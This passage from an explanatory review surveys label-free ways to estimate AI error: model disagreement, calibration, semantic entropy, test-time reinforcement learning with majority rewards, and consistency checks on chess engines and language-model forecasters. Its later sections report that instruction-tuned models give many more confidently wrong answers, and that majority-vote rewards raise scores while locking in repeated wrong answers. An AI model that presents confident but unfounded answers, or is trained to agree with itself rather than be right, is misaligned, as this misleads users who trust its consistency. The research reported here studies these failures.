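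They illustrate this with two common assumptions about how data change. Here is a simpler version with made-up numbers. In winter, half the patients at a clinic have flu, and 90% of those with flu cough, compared with 30% of those without. A classifier that diagnoses flu in anyone who coughs is right 80% of the time. In summer, the share of patients who cough falls from 60% to 36%. How accurate is the classifier now?

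- Flu may have become rarer while its symptoms stayed the same, which researchers call *label shift*. To get 36% coughing, 10% of patients must have flu. The classifier is right about 90% of these and 70% of the others, so its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72%.
- Coughing may have become rarer while a cough still means the same thing, which is called *covariate shift*. In winter, 75% of the patients who coughed had flu and 87.5% of those who didn't cough were free of it. If that still holds, the accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 83%.

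The records of who coughed are the same in both cases, so a method that correctly gives 72% under label shift must give the wrong answer under covariate shift.

Garg and colleagues also tested the disagreement method on many datasets, including some of text. They trained copies of DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify Amazon reviews and online comments. The method's error estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points on the reviews and 17 on the comments. On the reviews, estimates based on the model's average confidence were off by only 2.4 points.

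Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled training data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of new examples above that threshold. The estimate was off by 1.6 points on the Amazon reviews, but by 7 to 18 points on images of new subtypes of familiar categories, where disagreement was off by 21 to 30. The method assumes that the threshold still works on the new data, and Garg and colleagues say that, like any method, it must fail for some kinds of change.

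### Language models

Training a large language model twice from scratch is usually too expensive, but a developer can fine-tune one model several times. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines whether agreement between such copies can predict accuracy on unfamiliar data, using a related method that compares agreement on familiar and unfamiliar data. Agreement predicted accuracy reliably only when the copies started with different random weights in their final layer. Changing the order or subset of training examples was not enough. Lightly fine-tuned copies share most of what they learned in the original training, so they may also share most of their errors. This could explain the poor results on Amazon reviews.

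Asking one model the same question twice, with some randomness in how it answers, takes less compute than training a second copy. Jiang and colleagues point out that their proof covers this case too. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the rate at which two sampled answers disagree equals the error rate of a sampled answer. That rate can be higher than the error rate of the model's most common answer. In the calibrated example above, a sampled answer is wrong 32% of the time, but the most common answer is wrong only 20% of the time.

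Whether a language model is calibrated in this way depends on its training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

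They suggest that ordinary training produces this calibration as a side effect. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of its favourite answer would improve its text predictions, so training should already have made that correction. But this works only if the model can easily predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is harder when it reasons step by step first, and calibration was worse in that case. It was also worse after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to follow requests by rewarding good responses. These tests measured calibration only for the most common answer, while Jiang and colleagues' proof requires calibration for all the answers together.

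*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six models that had both a base and an instruction-tuned version. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised calibration error by 13.1%, and using the chat format most people use added another 2.7%. Disagreement is therefore least reliable for the kind of model most people use, and when a model is overconfident, disagreement tends to underestimate its error rate.

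Disagreement also misses systematic errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* reports that for 78% of the highly consistent wrong answers to the finance questions described earlier, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. These cases make up about 47% of all wrong answers. If a model were perfectly calibrated, an answer it gave every time would always be right. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tries to catch such confident errors by measuring how unlikely the answer is according to a second model.

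Agreement can still help to compare models or adjust their confidence, even if it doesn't give the error rate directly. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) divides a language model's data labels into consistent and inconsistent ones. For GPT-3.5, the ratio of the two correlated with accuracy at 0.93. But the ratio isn't itself an error rate, because estimates that are all 20 points too low can correlate perfectly with the truth.

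*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between two answers instead of correct labels to adjust a model's confidence. When the language of the questions changed after this adjustment, the method had an average calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's token probabilities. But when the kind of maths problem changed, a version that calculated confidence from those token probabilities did worse than the unadjusted probabilities. The relationship between token probability and agreement apparently differed between sets of problems.

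## Detecting false answers by asking the same model again

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy are methods for detecting false answers by asking a language model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree. They work when a model's errors vary between attempts, but they can't catch an error the model makes every time. Ordinary training for chat appears to make such errors more common. Some researchers now also train models by rewarding consistent answers, which raises test scores but can make wrong answers as consistent as right ones.

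### How to measure self-agreement

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) checks a long answer one sentence at a time, without a database of facts or access to the model's internal probabilities. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model for an answer, then send the same prompt several more times to collect further samples.
2. For each sentence in the original answer, judge whether each sample supports it.
3. Score the sentence by the share of samples that don't support it.

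Suppose a model writes in a biography that its subject studied in Leeds, but when it writes 20 more biographies of the same person, only 3 support this. The sentence scores 17/20 = 0.85, which suggests that the model made it up.

For the second step, the survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists methods that compare word sequences, compare numerical representations of meaning, or ask questions about the text and compare the answers. A user can also ask a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. This method did best on 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, but it takes a lot of computation.

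Semantic entropy measures how widely a set of answers spreads over different meanings. In *Nature*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, collect ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same. Two answers go into one group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. A language model or a smaller specialised model judges the entailment. If p is the share of answers in each group, then

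semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where Σ adds up the groups. For ten answers that split 7/2/1, this gives

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A more accurate estimate also uses the probabilities that the model gives to its answers, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well.

| Ten answers split | Semantic entropy |
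|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9/1 | 0.33 |
| 8/2 | 0.50 |
| 7/2/1 | 0.80 |
| All different | 2.30 |

If a model names Canberra all ten times it is asked for the capital of Australia, its answers have an entropy of 0. The entropy is also 0 if it names Sydney all ten times. Treating low entropy as a sign of truth therefore assumes that a model answers more consistently when it is right than when it is wrong. This is plausible if the model has learned the right answer to some questions and guesses at random on the rest. It is less plausible if the model has learned something false, or if it is much more likely to make one wrong guess than any other.

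The assumption can also fail when the answers are correct. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. Both were correct, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

### What the 2024 tests measured

Farquhar and colleagues report how well entropy separates wrong answers from right ones as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

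For example, suppose three wrong answers have entropies of 0.80, 0.50 and 0, and three right answers have entropies of 0.33, 0 and 0. This gives nine pairs of a wrong answer and a right one. The wrong answers at 0.80 and 0.50 each have higher entropy than all three right answers. The wrong answer at 0 ties with two, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (3 + 3 + 1)/9 = 0.78. If the model had repeated the second wrong answer every time, that answer's entropy would also be 0, and the AUROC would fall to (3 + 1 + 1)/9 = 0.56.

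The 2024 tests used six chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from exact wordings, without grouping by meaning, scored 0.691. A classifier trained on labelled examples to predict errors from the model's internal state scored 0.687.

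Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For instance, when asked which protein a cancer drug targets, one model sometimes gave the correct variant and sometimes a similar incorrect one. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a misconception or systematically reasons badly, and they write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

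The AUROC figures nevertheless include every kind of wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must have been a main source of error, because their method outperformed the trained classifier, which could in principle also detect consistent errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because the classifier may have been poor at detecting both kinds of error. But an AUROC of 0.79 does mean that many of those models' errors varied between attempts.

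### More confident errors after training for chat

Training a base model for chat tends to make it overconfident, as the previous section described. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects confident errors. They compared five base models with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of them. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families. Each model answered 22,267 short factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and the rest from TriviaQA.

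Huang and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the probabilities that a model gave to the pieces of its answer. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if this average was at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the tuned models made between 560 and 2,061. Each tuned model made 10 to 35 times as many as its base model.

Confident right answers also became more common, but by much less. For Qwen3-8B, about 3% of the base model's confident answers were wrong, compared with 26% of the tuned model's. The exact figures are uncertain because one of the paper's tables gives a 35-fold increase in confident errors for this pair and another gives a tenfold increase. The tables also conflict on whether tuning improved overall accuracy, but both show at least a tenfold increase in confident errors for every pair they include.

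The chat format is responsible for some of the effect. When Huang and colleagues removed it in tests of three pairs, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. They also followed Tülu 3, a model whose developers published each stage of its training:

| Stage of training | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
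|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After imitating example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After rewards for verifiably correct answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Their explanation centres on the preference stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Let Δ be how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. DPO minimises

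−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β is a positive constant. The slope of this loss is −βσ(−βΔ), which shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the two answers, even when the model doesn't know the relevant fact.

Huang and colleagues found that capping the gap for one Mistral model reduced confident errors only from 1,630 to 1,591 after one pass through the training data, but from 2,409 to 1,559 after eight passes. The cap therefore helps most with unusually long preference training, and it doesn't explain why confident errors also increased at the other stages.

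### Which answers the fall in AUROC covers

Many of these errors recur when the model is asked again. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors from two tuned models and asked each question ten more times with moderate randomness. They report that 68% of the errors persisted for Mistral-7B and 72% for Qwen3-8B, while the correct answer appeared in only about 7% and 6% of new attempts. More randomness made the models repeat themselves less but hardly helped identify the errors.

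*The Alignment Paradox* also reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for tuned models. It doesn't state which questions these figures cover. The 0.51 is close to the results of a separate test that used only confident answers, 500 right and 500 wrong for each model. In that test, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B. Using only confident answers makes detection harder because it removes most of the questions on which a model's answers vary. If the 0.78 covers all questions and the 0.51 covers only those answered confidently, the choice of questions explains part of the drop.

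The earlier results also suggest that the 0.51, which is close to guessing, doesn't apply to tuned models on an ordinary mix of questions. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models, all tuned for chat or instructions, and semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for each family on questions that included TriviaQA. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that self-agreement barely helps to identify which of a tuned model's most confident answers are wrong. For Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, the most confident answers made up between a quarter and a third of the total, and about a quarter of these confident answers were wrong.

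A user who can see the model's probabilities can detect the false answers in this group somewhat better. The spread of probability over possible next words detected them with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. Small differences in the model's certainty remained, but ten samples were too few to reveal them.

Small open models are useful for this research because anyone can compare them before and after tuning, while leading companies rarely release their base models. The comparison shows that common training methods can produce confident errors that a model repeats. It can't show how often this happens in much larger models, which know more obscure facts and may have had more training in admitting ignorance. The tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made more confident errors than the 8-billion one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

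Evidence from larger models is less direct. Self-agreement was still informative on the finance questions described earlier, but a user who trusted every consistent answer from GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 would have missed most of the errors.

### Errors that follow other errors

A long answer can contain many false claims, and the later ones may be harder to detect. Once a model has falsely written that a politician trained as a chemist, it predicts the rest of the biography from text that includes that claim. It may then name a university chemistry department with little uncertainty.

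Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using web searches to check their claims. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The later errors were also nearly four times as numerous as the initial ones (10,900 compared with 2,858).

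One false claim also made the next claim more likely to be false. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. Some of this effect could come from difficult subjects producing several errors in a row, but it remained when Chakrabarti considered only answers with both true and false claims.

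Lower entropy on false claims doesn't by itself show how many of them a detector would miss. If entropy falls just as much on true claims later in an answer, a lower threshold for that part of the answer could still separate true claims from false ones. But a single threshold for the whole answer, set to catch the first error in a run, will tend to miss the errors that follow.

### Asking different models

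If one model keeps repeating an error, another model may disagree with it. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) extends semantic entropy to a team of models by dividing 40 samples equally among them and grouping the pooled answers by meaning. Suppose one model gives the same wrong answer 20 times and another gives the right answer 20 times. Each model's entropy is 0, but the entropy of the pooled answers is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which correctly signals a problem.

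Till and colleagues formed teams from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 sets of questions. Pooling was most reliable for teams of strong models with similar abilities. For 586 such teams, they compared the pooled answers with the same number of samples from a single member:

| Team compared with | Average change in AUROC | Average change in accuracy | Teams with higher AUROC |
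|---|---|---|---|
| Its best member | +1.8% | +1.3% | 92% |
| Its median member | +5.6% | +3.7% | 100% |
| Its worst member | +18.8% | +9.7% | 100% |

These are relative changes, so a 1.8% improvement on an AUROC of 0.80 would raise it to about 0.81. The median member is a fair comparison for someone who doesn't know which model will do best on a new kind of question. Compared with the best member, pooling helped consistently but only slightly.

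Pooling still requires errors to vary, now from one model to another, and different models often make the same errors. If every model in a team names Sydney, the pooled entropy is still 0. Most of the tests were also multiple-choice, which limits how many different wrong answers two models can give.

Till and colleagues found that pooling several models beat the best model in the pool more reliably as the models got stronger. They suggest that stronger models make more intelligent guesses and so tend to repeat the same wrong answer, while weaker models guess more randomly. They didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, checking whether a model agrees with itself will become a weaker test for false answers as models improve, and there will be more reason to ask several models.

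### Rewarding the majority answer

Self-agreement can also serve as a training signal. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model learns from questions without known answers, often the same questions that researchers then use to test it. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, follow the original procedure:

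1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. The most common answer becomes the target, whether or not it is correct.
3. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the target and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Using 32 of the answers, the training makes rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

The procedure then repeats with the updated model. In this literature, "majority" means the most common answer, even if it appears in fewer than half of the samples.

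Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, analyse a simplified version in which each possible answer has its own score, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. Suppose that N of the G sampled answers give a particular answer, and that the most common answer makes up a fraction f of the samples. A training step then changes that answer's score in proportion to

(N/G)(1 − f) if it is the most common answer

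−(N/G)f if it is not

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 10 are correct, and 4 give other wrong answers. Here f is 18/32 = 0.56. By the formula above, the common wrong answer gains 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.25, and the correct answer loses 0.31 × 0.56 = 0.18. The wrong answer's lead is likely to grow in the next round.

Despite this, TTRL produces large average gains. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) trained seven models on mathematics and science questions, in 42 combinations of model and question set. Majority rewards raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points. For models specialised in mathematics, the change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 41.

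Accuracy can rise this way without the model learning to solve anything new. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, the correct answer is the most common, making up 70% of the samples. On the other 40, the most common answer is wrong and makes up 45% of the samples, while the correct answer makes up 25%. A single sampled answer is right 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 52% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, because it gains more on the first group than it loses on the second.

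Results on questions of different difficulty are consistent with this. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small mathematics model improved from 26% to 95% on the easiest of five levels in a standard test, but only from 22% to 47% on the hardest. Wrong majorities also became much more common as questions got harder.

### Why a wrong majority can still help

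When the wrong answers differ from one another, most of the rewards can be correct even though the target is wrong. The table compares Shen and colleagues' example with an invented case in which the wrong answers vary more.

| 32 answers to one question | Concentrated errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, which is wrong | 18 | 6 |
| Correct answer | 10 | 4 |
| Other wrong answers | 4 | 22, all different |
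| Rewards that match correctness | 4 | 22 |
| Change for the most common answer | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| Change for the correct answer | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Total change for other wrong answers | −0.07 | −0.13 |

In the scattered case, 22 wrong answers correctly earn a reward of 0, and training mostly makes wrong answers less likely. Shen and colleagues found that about 94% of rewards were correct in one training run on mathematics questions. In a run with a different model on harder questions, 61% were correct.

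In both cases, though, training still reinforces a wrong answer on the question itself, so the benefit has to come from other questions, which affect the same model parameters. According to Hwang and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at many questions at once. Inconsistent errors on different questions push the parameters in different directions and tend to cancel, so the combined update resembles one based on true answers. This could help explain why some models end up more accurate than the majority votes they were trained on, as Mehrish and Vascon note.

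The explanation depends on errors varying across questions as well as across samples. If a model misapplies the same formula to every problem of a certain type, its errors will add up instead of cancelling.

### Locking in a wrong answer

Once an answer leads, each round of training tends to increase its lead. Hwang and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions and treated a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. They continued training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and no other answer overtook the leading answer in any of the 1,792 decided cases.

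Luck can determine which answer wins. If two answers start with similar probabilities, a few unrepresentative samples can put the less likely one ahead, and training then reinforces it. In one of Hwang and colleagues' simulations, the answer that started in second place won 30% of the time.

More samples reduce this kind of luck, but they don't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of error. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 40% of the time. A majority vote is then wrong about 68% of the time with 5 samples, 88% with 33 and 98% with 101. Wang and colleagues point out that the votes generally don't show which questions are like this, because a large majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

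Lin and colleagues tracked individual problems to find out how often training made models less accurate. Across three models and two sets of mathematics problems, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. The declines were concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which got worse on 54% of the problems in the standard MATH-500 set. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%.

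These figures overstate the damage. Llama-3.2-3B's overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 44% to 52%, so it can't have lost the ability to solve 54% of the problems, and many of the declines must have been partial. But on the problems it ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer's share of the votes fell from about 58% initially to almost none by the last third of training.

Lin and colleagues watch for this by measuring how often the majority answer changes between training steps. A high rate shows that the outcome is still open, so their method gives smaller rewards and protects answers with a substantial minority of the votes. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's average score on four tests from 24.1% to 29.2%. But the rate doesn't indicate which answer is correct, and it is low for any question the model consistently got wrong from the start.

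### When agreement stops being evidence

In the invented example of 100 questions, before training, the leading answer had 70% of the samples when it was right and 45% when it was wrong, so a threshold between the two would have separated right answers from wrong ones. After training, it had 100% in both cases. Accuracy rose from 52% to 60% and average agreement rose from 60% to 100%, but the AUROC of semantic entropy fell to 0.5.

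Something similar seems to have happened to Llama-3.1-8B in one of Shen and colleagues' experiments. On a set of competition mathematics questions, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 49.5% after training on majority rewards. Given 32 attempts at each question, the trained model found the correct answer at least once for only 50% of them. It was therefore right almost every time on half of the questions and never right on the rest. If it had also settled on one wrong answer for each question it missed, as this training encourages, its self-agreement would look the same on those questions as on the ones it answered correctly.

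The same model did much better when Shen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of common ones, getting 88% right on a single attempt and finding the correct answer to 95% of the questions within 32 attempts. Majority rewards had improved its accuracy, but they had also made it stop producing correct answers it could have learned to give.

No one can tell from a trained model's consistency alone how much of it comes from knowledge and how much from the reward. Forecasting systems have the same problem, since training can make their predictions consistent without making them accurate. A developer who wants to use self-agreement to detect errors therefore needs to know whether training also used it, and to check self-agreement against correct answers both before and after training.

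Evidence from outside the model's own votes helps. Liao and colleagues had a language model turn each solution into a short program and gave extra votes to answers that the program confirmed. For one small model, this raised accuracy on a difficult competition from 15.8% to 20.8%. Shen and colleagues trained a separate model to recognise wrong majorities, using questions that had known answers and didn't overlap with the new ones. On one large set of responses, this cut the number of rewarded wrong answers by 73%.

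## Logical consistency checks on chess engines and forecasters

An evaluator can ask a system different but related questions and check whether the answers are logically consistent. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it can't sensibly give the team a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. At least one of those numbers is wrong, even if nobody knows the right ones, so such checks reliably find errors. Using them to rank systems is harder to justify because it assumes that more consistent systems are more accurate. This has often held for the language models that researchers have compared, although a perfectly consistent system can still be useless.

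### What a violation proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe the method in general terms. Let P be a relation between questions and Q a relation between answers, such that whenever some questions satisfy P, their true answers must satisfy Q. A system f is consistent if, for all questions x₁, x₂, …,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

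In the World Cup example, P means that the first event can't happen without the second, and Q means that the first probability is no higher than the second. Forecasts of 50% and 40% violate Q, so at least one of them is wrong, but the violation doesn't show which.

Passing the check doesn't prove anything about accuracy. Forecasts of 5% and 20% satisfy Q even if Argentina's real chances are 15% and 90%. Adding more checks doesn't change this. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) bases its argument on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If a set of forecasts contains no contradictions, then some probability distribution fits all of them. No further test of the same forecasts can then find a contradiction, but the distribution may still describe the world very badly.

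A violation proves an error only if the questions are related in the way the evaluator thinks. "Will the company launch the phone by June?" and "Will the phone be on sale in Europe by June?" look similar, but a forecaster may be right to answer them differently. This assumption is about the questions rather than the system, so people can check it by reading them. It needs checking because researchers often use a language model to write the related questions. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and still warn that they may have missed some that describe different events.

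Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, measured how often this goes wrong. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write sets of questions that were supposed to cover every possible outcome exactly once, and an LLM judge rejected 35 of the 404 sets. The researchers then read 150 approved sets, 50 for each of three kinds of relation, and found no mistakes. Finding no mistakes in 50 sets is compatible with an error rate of almost 6% for that kind of relation.

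### Contradictions in chess engines

Chess engines play better than any human, so people can't reliably grade an engine's evaluation of a single position. They can recognise two positions that must have the same value. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates positions from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player will win). They let it search 400 positions for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play, and checked four rules:

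- *Mirroring.* Swapping White's and Black's positions, along with whose turn it is, shouldn't change the rating.
- *Rotation or reflection.* Turning or flipping the board shouldn't change the rating if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
- *Forced move.* If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change that player's chances.
- *Recommended move.* Making the move that the engine considers best should hardly change them either.

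The table gives the share of positions where two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

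A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale, and 0.09% of 200,000 positions is about 180. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move was a blunder that allowed White to checkmate.

The recommended-move rule is approximate. Uncertainty falls as a game goes on, so an engine's evaluation should change slightly even with perfect play. Fluri and colleagues don't count such small changes as failures.

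These percentages aren't the engine's error rate, because Leela could misjudge a position and its mirror image by the same amount, and the check would miss it. The failure rate also depends on which positions are tested. When Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions worse, it found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions per evaluation reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also failed every kind of check at least occasionally. Fluri and colleagues conclude that stronger engines aren't necessarily more consistent, which is a reason to be wary of using these checks to rank engines.

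### The arbitrage metric

Forecasts contain many more contradictions than chess ratings do. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points for 11% of events with GPT-4 and 53% with GPT-3.5. They also asked the same question repeatedly and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the large differences between answers to paraphrased questions.

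*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures different kinds of contradiction in one unit, the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The paper treats the forecaster as running a market in which a trader can move the price of an event from p to p′. The trader receives ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss.

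Suppose the forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its not happening. A trader moves these prices to t and 1 − t, which add up to 1. The trader's total profit is

ln(t/a) + ln(t/(1 − b)) if the event happens

ln((1 − t)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − t)/b) if it doesn't

The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, and it is highest when t makes them equal. Solving for t gives

guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

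If a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, this is −2 ln(√0.2 + √0.3) = −2 ln(0.995), or about 0.01. The trader sets t to about 0.45 and makes the same small profit whatever happens. If b = 0.5, the forecasts are consistent and the profit is zero. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they allow a profit of 0.057, because the metric penalizes errors near 0 or 1 more heavily.

The profit is also the minimum amount by which the corrected forecasts beat the originals on the log score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities given to what happened. In the example with 0.5 and 0.6, the originals lose 1.61 points if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The contradiction proves only that less than 1% of this loss was avoidable. Much more of it may have been, but the check can't detect that.

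Paleka and colleagues count any profit of at least 0.01 as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of the checks on negated and reworded questions. Newer models still contradict themselves. When Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search, the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%.

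### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Contradictions between forecasts can be detected immediately, while finding out whether a forecast was right can take years. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028, and nobody can grade the answers to those questions yet. Using the checks to compare forecasters makes sense only if the more consistent forecasters will turn out to be more accurate.

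To test this, they used questions about events after the models' training data ended. The questions already had answers, and some came from forecasting websites while others were generated from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The table shows the correlation between the Brier score and the arbitrage profit. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. F is the forecast, and P, Q and R are events. The last column applies each rule to a forecaster that answers 50% to every question.

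| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(P reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 | Passes |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Passes |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Passes |
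| Or | F(P or Q) is at least F(P) and F(Q), and at most F(P) + F(Q) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Passes |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 | Fails |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Passes |
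| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The conditional probability check was the best guide to accuracy. The negation check was a fairly good guide on the website questions, but on the news questions the forecasters that did better on it tended to be less accurate. The 0.92 correlation is the highest of 40 that Paleka and colleagues report for individual checks, so luck may have raised it. The 0.71 on the other questions suggests that luck doesn't fully explain it.

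The forecasters' Brier scores also correlated with the models' error rates on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. MMLU doesn't test forecasting, so the correlation probably arises because more capable models do better on most things, including consistency and forecasting. Arbitrage profit across all ten checks correlated with Brier scores only slightly more strongly than MMLU did, although a second measure of inconsistency, based on how much random sampling would vary, reached 0.85 and 0.66. If general ability causes both consistency and good forecasting, consistency could still give a rough ranking of ordinary models, but it would stop working for a model that someone had made more consistent without making it more capable.

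The evidence comes from only eight language models, some with more than one prompt. Paleka and colleagues also left out every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because very weak models that are bad at both consistency and accuracy would raise the correlation. However, someone using consistency because the outcomes aren't known yet can't tell which forecasters to leave out.

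### Fifteen newer models

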